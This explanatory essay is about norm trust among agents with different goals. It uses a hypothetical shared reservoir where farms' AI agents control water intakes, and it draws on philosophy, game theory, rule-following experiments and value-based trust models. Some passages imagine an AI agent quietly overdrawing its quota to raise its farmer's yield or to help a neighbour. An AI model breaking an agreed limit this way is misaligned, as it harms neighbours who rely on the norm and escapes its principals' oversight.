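# Trust among agents with different goals: how shared values help norms to be kept

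## What does it mean to trust an agent to keep the norms?

Norm trust is one agent's expectation that another will keep the accepted norms even when it could violate them. People depend on it wherever they share something that nobody guards constantly, such as a fishing ground or an irrigation canal. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have mostly studied trust between two people or between a person and a machine. Norm trust also has to hold in larger groups whose members want different things, and some of those members may now be AI systems acting for different owners. Theorists disagree about how far such trust depends on compatible values: some include shared values in the definition of trust, while others think people can trust one another without them.

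### Agents, goals, values and norms

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system. When an AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, that person or organisation is its principal and is responsible for what the agent does. A goal is an outcome that an agent is trying to bring about, such as a full barn by October. A value lasts longer than a goal. It is a standard, such as fairness or security, that an agent uses to rank both outcomes and the ways of reaching them.

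*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) takes its account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In Schwartz's theory, values guide people's choice of actions, and people can rank them by importance. He names ten broad values, some of which are compatible (conformity and security) while others conflict (benevolence and power). Chhogyal and colleagues find these ten too coarse for telling agents apart, since probably every agent holds all of them, so they compare agents on more concrete values. They also let the relevant values change with the task. For example, someone buying furniture may care about function but not beauty for that purchase.

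A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and that each of them can break, so a pump that physically can't exceed a limit isn't keeping a norm when it stays under that limit. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm.

In a hypothetical farming district, several farms and a public utility draw water from the same reservoir, and each uses an AI agent to open and close its intake. They have agreed on a quota norm, under which nobody takes more than an allotted share in a season. Nothing in the machinery enforces the quota, so any of the agents could overdraw. One farmer wants high yields, another wants reserves left in the reservoir against drought, and the utility's managers want a steady supply for the town. The agents are heterogeneous, meaning they differ in goals, values, abilities or design. Together with their principals,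 they form a mixed system, in which people and AI agents act under common norms and depend on one another.

Agents can share values without sharing goals, or share goals without sharing values. The farmer who wants yield and the farmer who wants reserves may both care most about fairness, so neither would take a neighbour's water. Two other farmers may both want the biggest harvest the land will bear, but one ranks fairness above income and stops at the quota, while the other ranks income first and sees the quota as an obstacle. A neighbour who knows only their goal can't tell which of them will exceed the quota.

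### Help, habit and norm-keeping

The definition of trust that engineers know best comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how operators use automatic machinery. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator may trust the autopilot and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on. According to *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, Lee and See's definition is one of the two that researchers cite most. The other, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* connects the two by treating this willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk.

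Lee and See's definition suits a pilot and an autopilot. It suits the reservoir much less well, because the farmer expects the utility to stay within its share, not to help her get the yield she wants. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), from which much of the philosophical debate descends, gives clearer examples of trust between parties who aren't advancing each other's ends. Soldiers who put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. British burglars and police, she writes, used to trust each other not to carry deadly weapons.

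If "helping" includes holding fire, because staying alive is a goal too, then any rule-abiding opponent counts as a helper, and the definition no longer separates a partner from a rival who plays fair. The same behaviour can also earn one kind of trust while undermining the other. An AI agent that quietly overdraws to raise its farmer's yield has earned her trust in Lee and See's sense, but it has given every neighbour a reason to withdraw norm trust.

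People also mistake reliance on regular behaviour for norm trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes such reliance as prediction from past performance, without considering the other party's motives, commitments or values. Suppose a farm has never exceeded its quota because its pump is too small. The neighbours can predict its draw accurately, but if the farmer buys a bigger pump, his record doesn't show whether he will keep to the quota once he is able to exceed it. This is why the definition of norm trust includes the words "when it could". Chhogyal and colleagues make the related point that trust models built on past observations help little in a new situation, and they argue that knowing the other agent's values can fill the gap.

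Norm trust also shrinks as checking increases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a common view that, past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts him. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) says that agents trust promises to avoid the work of verifying them. If every intake had a tamper-proof meter, norm trust would apply only to what the meters miss.

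### What turns a breach into a betrayal

Kant's neighbours, in Baier's retelling, used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, and certainly would not have betrayed them. Trust is different, since "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down". (Baier separates betrayal from letting down, a distinction that most later writers ignore, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*.)

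Baier's explanation is that trust relies on another's goodwill, whereas mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or greed. After a poisoning scare, shoppers may go on buying food because they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They now rely on their fellow shoppers' fear and no longer trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, on this view, even someone who fully expects a person to act selfishly, and depends on it, isn't trusting that person. If Baier is right, when a farmer keeps to the quota only because he fears a fine, his neighbours can rely on him to keep to it without trusting him.

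Goodwill has problems as the dividing line between trust and mere reliance. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel goodwill towards them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Goodwill can also lead someone to breach trust, as Baier saw. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The babysitter means well but has acted in an untrustworthy way. An AI agent that exceeded the quota to send extra water to a struggling neighbour would be untrustworthy in the same way.

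Russell Hardin later replaced goodwill with self-interest, meaning the trusted person's stake in keeping the relationship going. Karen Jones at first kept goodwill and added that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She has since dropped goodwill because, read broadly, it means only that "some positive motive" is present. She now holds that a trustworthy person treats the other's reliance as a reason to act. That person's motive may be love, duty or conscientiousness, but not indifference or ill will.

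On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. In her example, a man comes to rely on his partner to make dinner every night. If she has never committed to this, and he knows that she would hate him to make it a matter of trust, she does not betray him by stopping. Margaret Urban Walker bases her account on the difference between expecting that people *will* do something and expecting it *of* them, and she includes "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives a trustworthy person may have. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) applies the idea to public officials, where a citizen mainly judges what commitments officials have and whether they are fulfilling them, and only secondarily whether they want to serve that citizen's interests.

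Norm trust fits Hawley's and Walker's accounts of trust. A farmer who has accepted the quota has made a commitment, and the others hold him to it. If he overdraws, he wrongs them, whereas a burst pipe would only disappoint them. Norm trust does not require him to keep the commitment for any particular reason, so experiments can test whether shared values support it. If shared values were part of its definition, that claim would be true by definition and no experiment could count against it. Several philosophers, including Bernd Lahno and Carolyn McLeod, do hold that trust involves an expectation of some shared values, norms or interests, and they may be right about trust in friendship or medicine.

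Norm trust covers less than people often mean by trust. The philosopher Andrew Kirton discusses an enlisted navy veteran whose ship sank. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers followed the rule, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, if the utility's agent keeps exactly to its quota at the reservoir in a bad drought while a neighbour's cattle die, the neighbour may never trust the utility again.

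Some philosophers argue that trust in AI is a category error, because a machine lacks the motives and commitments that only a full moral agent has. Gabriel and colleagues use the word more broadly, partly because people experience their dealings with AI systems as trust, and partly because people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built and tested it. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) warn against assuming that a machine has human intentions or moral commitments because a pattern is familiar from human dealings. Trusting an agent to keep a norm doesn't require that assumption. It requires that the agent could take more than its quota, that others hold it to a rule against doing so, and that they expect it to comply. If the agent breaks the rule and this is a betrayal, the betrayer is more likely to be the principal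 who agreed to the quota and then set the agent to work.

That principal may be an organisation, and Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof, then defends group trust with an account based on commitments. That account seems enough for the reservoir, since a utility can sign an agreement whether or not it has feelings.

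### Trustworthiness, competence and motive

Trust is an attitude of the one who trusts, while trustworthiness is the other party's disposition to keep norms when others rely on it, whether or not anyone believes in it. The two often don't match. Lee and See collect cases from automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators instead rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first mismatch overtrust and the second distrust. Both also do harm when people rely on each other to keep norms. Farmers who overtrust may find the reservoir empty in August, and farmers who distrust without cause may pump early because they expect everyone else to. They usually judge each other by reputation, a record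 or shared opinion of an agent's past conduct.

Trustworthiness is also relative to a party and a task. Jones points out that two people may count on someone for incompatible things, so that keeping faith with one requires failing the other. If a farmer orders their AI agent to exceed the quota, for example, the agent can't be trustworthy to both the farmer and the neighbours.

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust in an AI assistant, based on what could go wrong. Competence trust is the user's trust that the assistant has the skills to do what it should. Alignment trust is her trust that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards her, so that the technology fits her preferences, interests and values. A medical assistant fine-tuned on posts by non-experts might give compelling but unsafe advice, though nobody intended harm. A travel assistant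 might book flights with airlines that have paid for preferential treatment, while its user thinks of it as a friend with her tastes in mind; here the developer's motives are at fault. At the reservoir, an agent may overdraw because it misreads a gauge or because it gives the quota no weight. The same amount of water is lost either way, but better sensors would fix only the misreading.

Gabriel and colleagues say that they focus on users and their own assistants, and that a fuller account would include non-users. The neighbours at the reservoir are non-users of each other's agents. If a farmer ranks income above everything else, her neighbours have more to fear from her agent the better it serves her.

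### Three meanings of "aligned values"

Saying that agents have "aligned values" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

- Value similarity is how far two agents hold the same or compatible values.
- Norm-value fit is how far following a norm promotes the values of the agents it binds.
- Individual alignment is the conformity of a single AI system, in a test of that system alone, to what its developers or principals intend.

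Chhogyal and colleagues start from the idea that trust between two agents should rise with the number of values they share. If a client and her architect both value beauty, for example, she can trust him to deliver a beautiful design. Chhogyal and colleagues also adopt Lee and See's definition of trust, so their model concerns whom to ask for help, not whether a rival with similar values will keep to a quota. Some shared values also give agents good reason to be wary of each other, as when two farmers both value power over their neighbours.

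Similarity and fit can vary separately. Everyone at the reservoir might put fairness first, while the quota gives most of the water to the oldest farm because its founder dug the first ditch. Their values would be about as similar as people's can be, but the quota would offend nearly all of them. Alternatively, the first farmer might care most about income, the second about security and the utility's managers about public service. They would have little in common, but each would have their own reason to want a quota that keeps the reservoir from running dry to be kept, since it protects next year's crop, the drought reserve and the town's taps.

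Individual alignment is a different kind of measurement because it involves only one agent and its principal. A developer could run the first farmer's AI agent in a simulation of her farm and find that it does precisely what she intends. The agent would pass this test whether she intends to stay within the quota, which is good for her neighbours, or to have the largest harvest regardless of the harm to anyone else.

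## Why would an agent with its own goals keep a norm?

A farmer who wants the largest possible harvest would gain from taking more water than her quota allows. If she keeps to the quota anyway, she must have a reason that outweighs the extra water. She may want to keep dealing with her neighbours or fear a fine. She may be willing to do her part as long as the others do theirs and expect it of her. Or she may care about what the quota protects, in which case she has internalised the norm.

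These motives often occur together. Hardin (2004) points out that in a very small, close society, moral commitment and the wish to avoid sanctions both push people to cooperate, and either might be enough. Observing such a society wouldn't show which motive its members could do without. Game theorists therefore study the motives in simplified games, and experimenters try to remove them one at a time.

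### Future dealings

Suppose only two farms share the reservoir, and each season each farmer either complies with the quota or overdraws. If both comply, each gets a payoff R, here 3. If both overdraw, each gets P, here 1. If only one overdraws, that farmer gets T, here 5, and the other gets 0. In a single season, each farmer does better by overdrawing, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Yet if both overdraw, each gets less than if both had complied. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

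Repetition can change the outcome. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a farmer gives to a payoff next season compared with the same payoff now. It is low if she is impatient, or if she may have sold the farm by then. Suppose also that each farmer complies until the other overdraws once, and from then on overdraws for ever. A farmer who always complies gets R every season, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). If she overdraws now, she gets T once and P in every later season. Complying is at least as good for her if

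R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), so δ must be at least 0.5. A farmer whose δ is 0.6 values lasting cooperation at 7.5 and cheating at 6.5. A farmer whose δ is 0.4 values cooperation at 5 and cheating at about 5.7. Neither farmer has to care about fairness, or about the other, to have a reason to cooperate.

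The calculation assumes that each farmer notices the other's overdraw before the next season. If noticing takes two seasons, a cheat collects T twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. If both farmers know which season is the last, they overdraw in every season. Neither can be punished later for overdrawing in the last season, so both do it. Since they will overdraw then whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the season before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier season.

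Even two patient farmers may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other always to overdraw, neither gains by stopping. Permanent retaliation is also harsh, since one misread gauge ends cooperation for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) mentions the argument that close-knit groups tend to develop simple cooperative norms, because people often fail to understand delayed or disproportionate punishment. Lahno accepts that norms can be equilibria of repeated games, meaning patterns in which nobody gains by deviating alone. But he thinks rational choice theory needs substantial extension before it can give a consistent account of them.

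Russell Hardin's theory of trust as "encapsulated interest" starts from the same concern for future dealings. In this theory, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. Hardin writes in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests", as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on trust in digital records.

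Taking someone's interests into account is more than having interests that happen to coincide with theirs. An upstream farmer may stay under his water quota this year because he has planted a crop that needs little water. That suits his downstream neighbour, but he isn't considering her interests. He would be considering them if he left her share alone because he hoped to go on borrowing her harvester. If he then bought his own harvester, she would lose her reason to trust him, even though his values had not changed.

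The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that trust of this sort is only knowledge and power. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this oversimplifies, and borrows a counterexample from Hardin. If I hold a gun to your head, I have power over you and know that you have an overwhelming interest in obeying, but that isn't trust. A harder problem for Hardin is that people also keep norms when they have no relationship to protect, such as when they return lost wallets or leave tips in countries they may never visit again.

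### Sanctions

A sanction can give an agent a reason to comply even if it will never meet the others again. An agent that considers only average gains and losses compares its gain from a violation with the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. A fine of 20 with a one-in-five chance of detection costs it 4 on average. For such an agent, doubling the fine deters violations as much as doubling the chance of detection.

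Experiments leave little doubt that sanctions can work. In a public goods task, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to pay nothing. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, a meta-analysis, cite research in which such free riding falls dramatically once members can punish one another. (Punishing others costs effort or money too, which raises the question of who will do it in a group that disagrees.)

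It is harder to measure how much sanctions add to people's other motives. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to measure this in *Why people follow rules*, using experiments with 14,034 people, nearly all of them online. Each participant had to move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 money units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one every second. The rule, stated in the instructions, was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned. In the basic version, each person acted alone and anonymously, jumping the light harmed nobody, and nobody punished it. Even so, 55% to 70% waited.

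Gächter and colleagues then added motives for waiting, with new participants for each version. In the basic version, 55% waited. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance that violators would lose all their earnings from the task brought the figure to 62%, and a 90% chance brought it to 78%.

With a 10% chance of punishment, jumping the light still earned people more on average than waiting, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits predicts the tiny effect. When the chance was 90%, 22% of people still jumped the light, although the same comparison predicts that everybody would wait. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some of these people gambled on getting away with it, while others expected many people to break the rule and did the same. About 6% broke it no matter what they thought others would do.

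Sanctions can also backfire. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao found that combining weak punishment with information about the norm made people reciprocate more, but only when reciprocating cost fairly little. When it cost more, combining punishment with general information about how many others conformed could make things worse. Further experiments traced this effect to people who saw the punishment as unjustified.

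In a mixed system, the agent that breaks the norm may not be the one that suffers for it. If the district fines a farmer for overdrawing, the fine will restrain her AI agent only if she or its developer has made the agent give weight to her losses.

### What others do and what they demand

Much of the waiting at the red light had nothing to do with punishment, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a theory that can explain part of it. In her account, people follow social norms because of what they expect of one another. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), counts a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and when it applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

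- They believe that enough others follow it. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical expectations.
- They believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't. These are normative expectations.

Because the preference depends on both beliefs, a member who loses either one may stop complying without any change in her values. A norm can even exist while nobody follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes how starving hunters among the Ik, a people in Uganda, hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch. If the norm of reciprocity had disappeared, they would have had no need to evade it.

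Bicchieri also puts this preference into a utility function. In simplified notation it is

U = π − k·L.

Here π is the agent's material payoff and k, which is zero or more, is its sensitivity to the norm. L is the largest loss that a violator causes any other agent, compared with what that agent would have received if the violator had complied.

If the two farmers have only one season, they have no future dealings to protect. When a farmer expects her neighbour to comply, complying gives her 3. Overdrawing gives her 5 but cuts his payoff from 3 to 0, so its value to her is 5 − 3k, and she will comply if k is at least two-thirds. When she expects him to overdraw, the norm no longer binds her, and overdrawing gives her 1 while complying would give her 0 at best. Without the norm, overdrawing is always the better choice. With it, two norm-sensitive farmers each do best by matching the other,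 so they will keep the quota if they trust each other to keep it and break it otherwise.

On Bicchieri's account, neither of them has to like the quota. People can misjudge how many others support a norm and go on enforcing a rule that few of them want. In one study that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. So even if everyone keeps a norm, that is weak evidence that they share the value behind it.

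If a norm depends on people demanding compliance, people should expect others to punish those who break it. Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon (2011) tested this in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, using the trust game. An investor can send money to a trustee, the sum grows (usually triples), and the trustee decides how much to send back. In a survey that rewarded participants, they asked about punishing an investor who refuses to trust and a trustee who keeps everything. Participants expected that most people would not punish the investor, but most believed that most people would punish the trustee. Both results held for strangers and for friends.

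Reiersen (2018), in *Drivers of trust and trustworthiness*, used the same survey, and his participants also strongly believed that most people would punish untrustworthy behaviour. The finding about distrust is less secure, because people may punish a distrustful person by refusing to deal with him again, as Macko and Malawski (2021) argue in *Is trusting a norm?*, and a question about fines would miss this. The firmer finding, about untrustworthy behaviour, matters more for the reservoir. A farmer who has accepted the quota can expect trouble from her neighbours if she breaks it, while they probably won't fine anyone for watching her intake closely.

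*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) studied what people do when others break a rule that everyone says they ought to keep. It used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The experimenters shifted dividers' expectations towards selfishness or fairness, both about what other dividers did and about what those others thought one should do. When the two kinds of expectation conflicted, beliefs about what others did predicted how people divided the money. After accounting for those beliefs, the study found no significant effect of beliefs about what others approved of.

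Approval still matters. In the traffic-light task, Gächter and colleagues asked some participants what they would do at each level of disapproval, and others what they would do at each level of compliance. The share who would wait rose from 35% when hardly anyone disapproved of jumping the light to 56% when nearly everyone did, and from about 29% when hardly anyone else waited to 56% when nearly everyone did. So beliefs about approval and conduct each matter when people have only one to go on, but conduct seems to outweigh approval when the two conflict.

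Bad examples also influenced people more than good ones. When participants could watch others do the task first, seeing everyone wait made almost no difference. In groups of two or more, a single person jumping the light cut compliance by about eight percentage points. When all six people they watched jumped it, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who had watched nobody. At the reservoir, one farm visibly overdrawing would probably hurt the quota more than one more compliant farm would help it.

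### Holding the value

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that internalisation holds a society together. In his theory, people absorb shared values from childhood, mainly from parents and others close to them, until following the norms that embody those values becomes a need of their own. They feel guilt or shame at the thought of breaking a norm, and external sanctions play no part in their compliance.

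Several of the theory's predictions have failed. If people had internalised a norm, they should act on their own view of what is right, regardless of what they expect of others. Studies have found only a loose connection between people's attitudes and their actions. In research on discrimination, people's beliefs about what society demanded of them predicted their behaviour better than their personal views of what was right. Norms can also spread quickly among strangers, which is hard to explain if people acquire them only through years of upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that Parsons may have described moral norms, which people follow unconditionally, but not social norms in general.

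Some people do behave as Parsons expected. Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of their participants would wait at the light whatever others did or thought, and call this intrinsic respect for rules. These participants seem to have followed the rule because it was a rule. That isn't quite internalisation in the sense needed here, because waiting at a pointless traffic light serves no value that anyone could hold.

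The version with the donation comes closer, because its rule protected something people might care about. Overall compliance rose by only seven percentage points, but the share who would comply regardless of what they believed about others rose from about a quarter to 39%. This suggests that when a norm serves a value, compliance can depend less on what everyone else does. The evidence comes from small groups of online workers in the United States, who played for about a dollar under a rule set by an experimenter. People with more at stake, such as a farmer who could lose a crop, may behave differently.

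### The motives in one inequality

A simple model puts these motives on the same scale. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the research above. An agent complies if

g ≤ p·s + v,

where g is its gain from a violation, p the chance of detection, s the sanction and v the weight that the agent gives to the value the norm serves.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a special case of the inequality. The gain from overdrawing once is T − R, detection is certain and v is zero. The sanction is the loss of all future cooperation, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Substituting these values gives back the condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The inequality also covers Bicchieri's farmers in their single season, who face no sanction. Their gain is 2, and v is 3k as long as each expects the other to comply.

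At the reservoir, suppose the gain from overdrawing is 10, the chance of detection is 0.2 and the sanction is 20. The expected sanction is then 4, so an agent complies only if its v is at least 6. A neighbour who knows the other figures but not v can measure her norm trust as the probability that v ≥ g − p·s. If she thinks every value of v from 0 to 10 is equally likely, her trust is 0.4, and it rises to 0.8 if she learns that v is at least 5.

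| Chance of detection | Expected sanction | v needed to comply | Norm trust if v is between 0 and 10 | Norm trust if v is between 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the chance of detection to 0.4 raises trust in an agent with unknown values to 0.8, as does learning that its v is at least 5. In this model, monitoring can replace shared values. Baier would call the extra confidence only reliance, since it comes from the agent's fear of the sanction. That distinction might not matter to the farmers, but they would have to keep paying for the meters. If inspections fell back to their old level, trust in an agent with unknown values would return to 0.4, while trust in an agent whose v is at least 5 would still be 0.8.

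Shared values can protect the quota without meters when an agent has little to gain by breaking it, but not when the gain is large. Without monitoring, trust is zero in both groups, because the gain of 10 is as large as the highest v on the scale. If the gain were only 6, trust would be 0.4 for an agent with unknown values and 0.8 for one with a v of at least 5.

In the model, monitoring also adds less to trust when the neighbours already think well of an agent's values. Doubling inspections adds 0.4 to trust in an agent with unknown values but only 0.2 to trust in one whose v is at least 5. Robbins (2016) found a similar pattern when he asked people about simulated car repairs and group projects. The more people attributed the other party's trustworthiness to character rather than to the situation, the less social constraints increased their trust, with the effect approaching zero.

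### What the inequality leaves out

The model treats v as fixed, but Bicchieri's theory and the traffic-light experiments suggest that many people care less about a norm when others break it. Suppose that each agent's v is multiplied by the share of others it expects to comply. Agents whose v is between 5 and 10 start by expecting full compliance, and 80% of them comply. Once they expect 80%, an agent needs a v of 7.5 instead of 6 to comply, and only half do. Once they expect half, an agent needs a v of 12, which nobody has, so the norm collapses. Real groups probably wouldn't unravel so completely, since some people comply whatever others do, but a trust of 0.8 may be much less stable than it looks.

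Adding p·s to v also assumes that neither affects the other. If farmers see a fine as unjustified, as some participants did in the experiments by Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, imposing it may lower v so much that they have less reason to keep the quota than before. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz challenged the idea of adding up reasons in such cases. In his view, as Hoeft and colleagues (2025) explain it, people may weigh all their reasons for and against an action when no legal norm applies, but a legal norm simplifies the decision by replacing that weighing. A farmer who treats the quota this way does not calculate what she would gain by overdrawing.

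The gain from a violation isn't fixed either. It rises in a drought, when every litre is worth more. It may also rise with trust itself, because neighbours who trust one another leave more unguarded. Anderlini and Terlizzese (2017) describe a basic tension between people's trust and the incentive to cheat that it creates for others. The inequality leaves out this feedback. It also leaves out honest mistakes, such as when an agent with a v of 10 overdraws because it misread the gauge.

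Finally, the model assumes that the neighbours know the range in which v lies. They can't learn this by asking, since a farmer who plans to overdraw has every reason to say that she cares about the reservoir. Her record won't show it either, because when the chance of detection is 0.4, an agent with a v of 3 and an agent with a v of 9 both comply every season. If the chance dropped to 0.2, the agent with a v of 3 would start to overdraw. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) note in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that existing measures of norm compliance can't distinguish an agent that has internalised a norm from one that fears the sanction.

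## How can an agent's values tell others how far to trust it?

A farm's record can't show why its owner complies. Computer scientists who wanted software agents to trust one another still started from records, because conduct is easier to observe than values. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, gave an early formal account of trust that programmers could build into an artificial agent so that it could decide for itself whom to trust. Many later models estimate trust from the other agent's past conduct. Others use values, mainly when no useful record exists.

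### Trust from a record

One common estimate comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who had online trade in mind. Applied to promises, or to seasons under a quota, it is

trust = (kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2).

The estimate assumes that each agent keeps its promises with some fixed probability, which nobody else knows. Before any evidence, it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is equivalent to starting every agent with one kept promise and one broken promise on its record.

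A farm that has kept the quota in 8 seasons and broken it in 2 gets an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75. The plain proportion would be 0.8, but ten seasons aren't much evidence, so the formula moves the estimate towards 0.5. With 80 seasons kept and 20 broken, the estimate would be about 0.79.

A farm that has just arrived gets 0.5, which is only the formula's starting assumption. A farm that has kept the quota 50 times and broken it 50 times also gets 0.5, although its neighbours know it very well. Some later models therefore report how certain an estimate is as well as the estimate itself.

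Even a long record is a poor guide to new situations. Suppose the farm's 8 good seasons were all wet and its 2 bad ones were the only droughts. Its neighbours could then make separate estimates of 9/10 for wet seasons and 1/4 for droughts. The overall figure of 0.75 is too low for wet seasons and much too high for droughts. But if the district next faces something new, such as a buyer offering ten times the usual price for water, the neighbours' estimate returns to 0.5.

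AI agents also seem to base trust on a partner's record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often agents chose to check a partner, at a loss to themselves, over a series of puzzle games. After a partner had been reliable for several games, the agents checked it less and gave its record as the reason. Agents with the same prompt but no summary of earlier games checked far more. An agent that loses its memory therefore has to treat a partner it has worked with before as a new one.

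### Counting shared values

Chhogyal, Nayak, Ghose and Dam designed their 2019 model to fill this gap. Suppose agent A wants agent B to do something for it. Chhogyal and colleagues define A's trust in B for that action as a weighted sum:

trust = α × reliability + β × knowledge.

Reliability comes from B's past conduct. A weights the two parts by α and β. The knowledge part could include anything A knows about B, but the model uses only B's values. If B has no record, Chhogyal and colleagues allow A to set reliability to zero, which leaves only the knowledge part. This is harsh on newcomers, since zero is also the lowest reliability an agent can have.

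Each agent has a set of values for the action in question, even if it can't perform the action itself. For example, someone who can't drive still wants safety and comfort from a driver. The model rules out conflicts within an agent's set, on the assumption that nobody pursues conflicting values in a single action.

The value-based score is

score = (number of values A and B share) − (number of A's values that conflict with B's).

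The second term counts each of A's values that at least one of B's values opposes. Chhogyal and colleagues call these values the conflict set.

The paper's worked example uses letters, which can be replaced with named values to fit the reservoir case. A farmer is going away for the summer and wants a contractor to run her intake. For this job she values fairness, thrift, caution and tradition. The contractor values fairness, thrift, speed, daring and privacy. Suppose speed and daring both oppose caution.

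They share two values, fairness and thrift. Only one of her values, caution, conflicts with any of his, so her score for him is 2 − 1 = 1. Tradition and privacy don't affect the score because the other party neither shares nor opposes them.

His score for her is different. They share two values, but two of his, speed and daring, conflict with one of hers, so his score is 2 − 2 = 0. A model should allow for unequal trust, since trust between two people is often unequal. But the scores here differ only because he has two values where she has one, which isn't much of a reason for him to trust her less.

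### Choosing on someone else's behalf

The contractor finds that the pump needs a repair he can't do, so he has to choose a technician. The technician values fairness, speed and openness, but openness conflicts with privacy, which the contractor values. Chhogyal and colleagues propose a cautious rule and a bold rule for choosing with the farmer's values in mind, and compare them with a semi-independent rule, under which the contractor ignores her values.

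| Rule | Values that count as shared | Values that count as conflicting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Held by all three: fairness | The farmer's or contractor's values that the technician's oppose: caution, privacy | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Bold | Held by the technician and by the farmer, the contractor or both: fairness, speed | The same as under the cautious rule: caution, privacy | 2 − 2 = 0 |
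| Semi-independent | Held by the contractor and the technician: fairness, speed | The contractor's values that the technician's oppose: privacy | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The last rule is only semi-independent because the contractor still uses the values he attaches to the farmer's job. If he were hiring a technician for himself, he might care about different things.

The technician scores −1, 0 or 1 depending only on which rule is used. Some of this ordering holds for any three agents. The bold score is never below the cautious score, because both rules subtract the same conflicts and the bold rule counts at least as many shared values. The semi-independent score is also never below the cautious score, because the contractor and technician share any value that all three share, and ignoring the farmer can only remove conflicts.

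Either the bold or the semi-independent score can be higher. Suppose another technician values tradition and openness. The semi-independent rule gives her −1, because she shares no values with the contractor and her openness conflicts with his privacy. The bold rule also credits her for sharing tradition with the farmer, which raises her score to 0. If there are no conflicts among the three agents, the cautious score is never higher than the semi-independent score, which is never higher than the bold score.

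The choice of rule can also change who gets the job. Suppose the farmer has the same four values, the contractor has only fairness and thrift, and none of the values conflict. One candidate values thrift, and another values caution and tradition. Under the cautious rule, the first candidate wins by 1 to 0. Under the bold rule, the second wins by 2 to 1, although she shares no values with the contractor who is hiring her.

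A more common worry is that the bold rule may favour a candidate who resembles the contractor more than the farmer. Chhogyal and colleagues suggest subtracting from the candidate's score the difference between the number of values shared with the farmer and the number shared with the contractor. The original technician shares one value with the farmer and two with the contractor, so his bold score would fall from 0 to −1.

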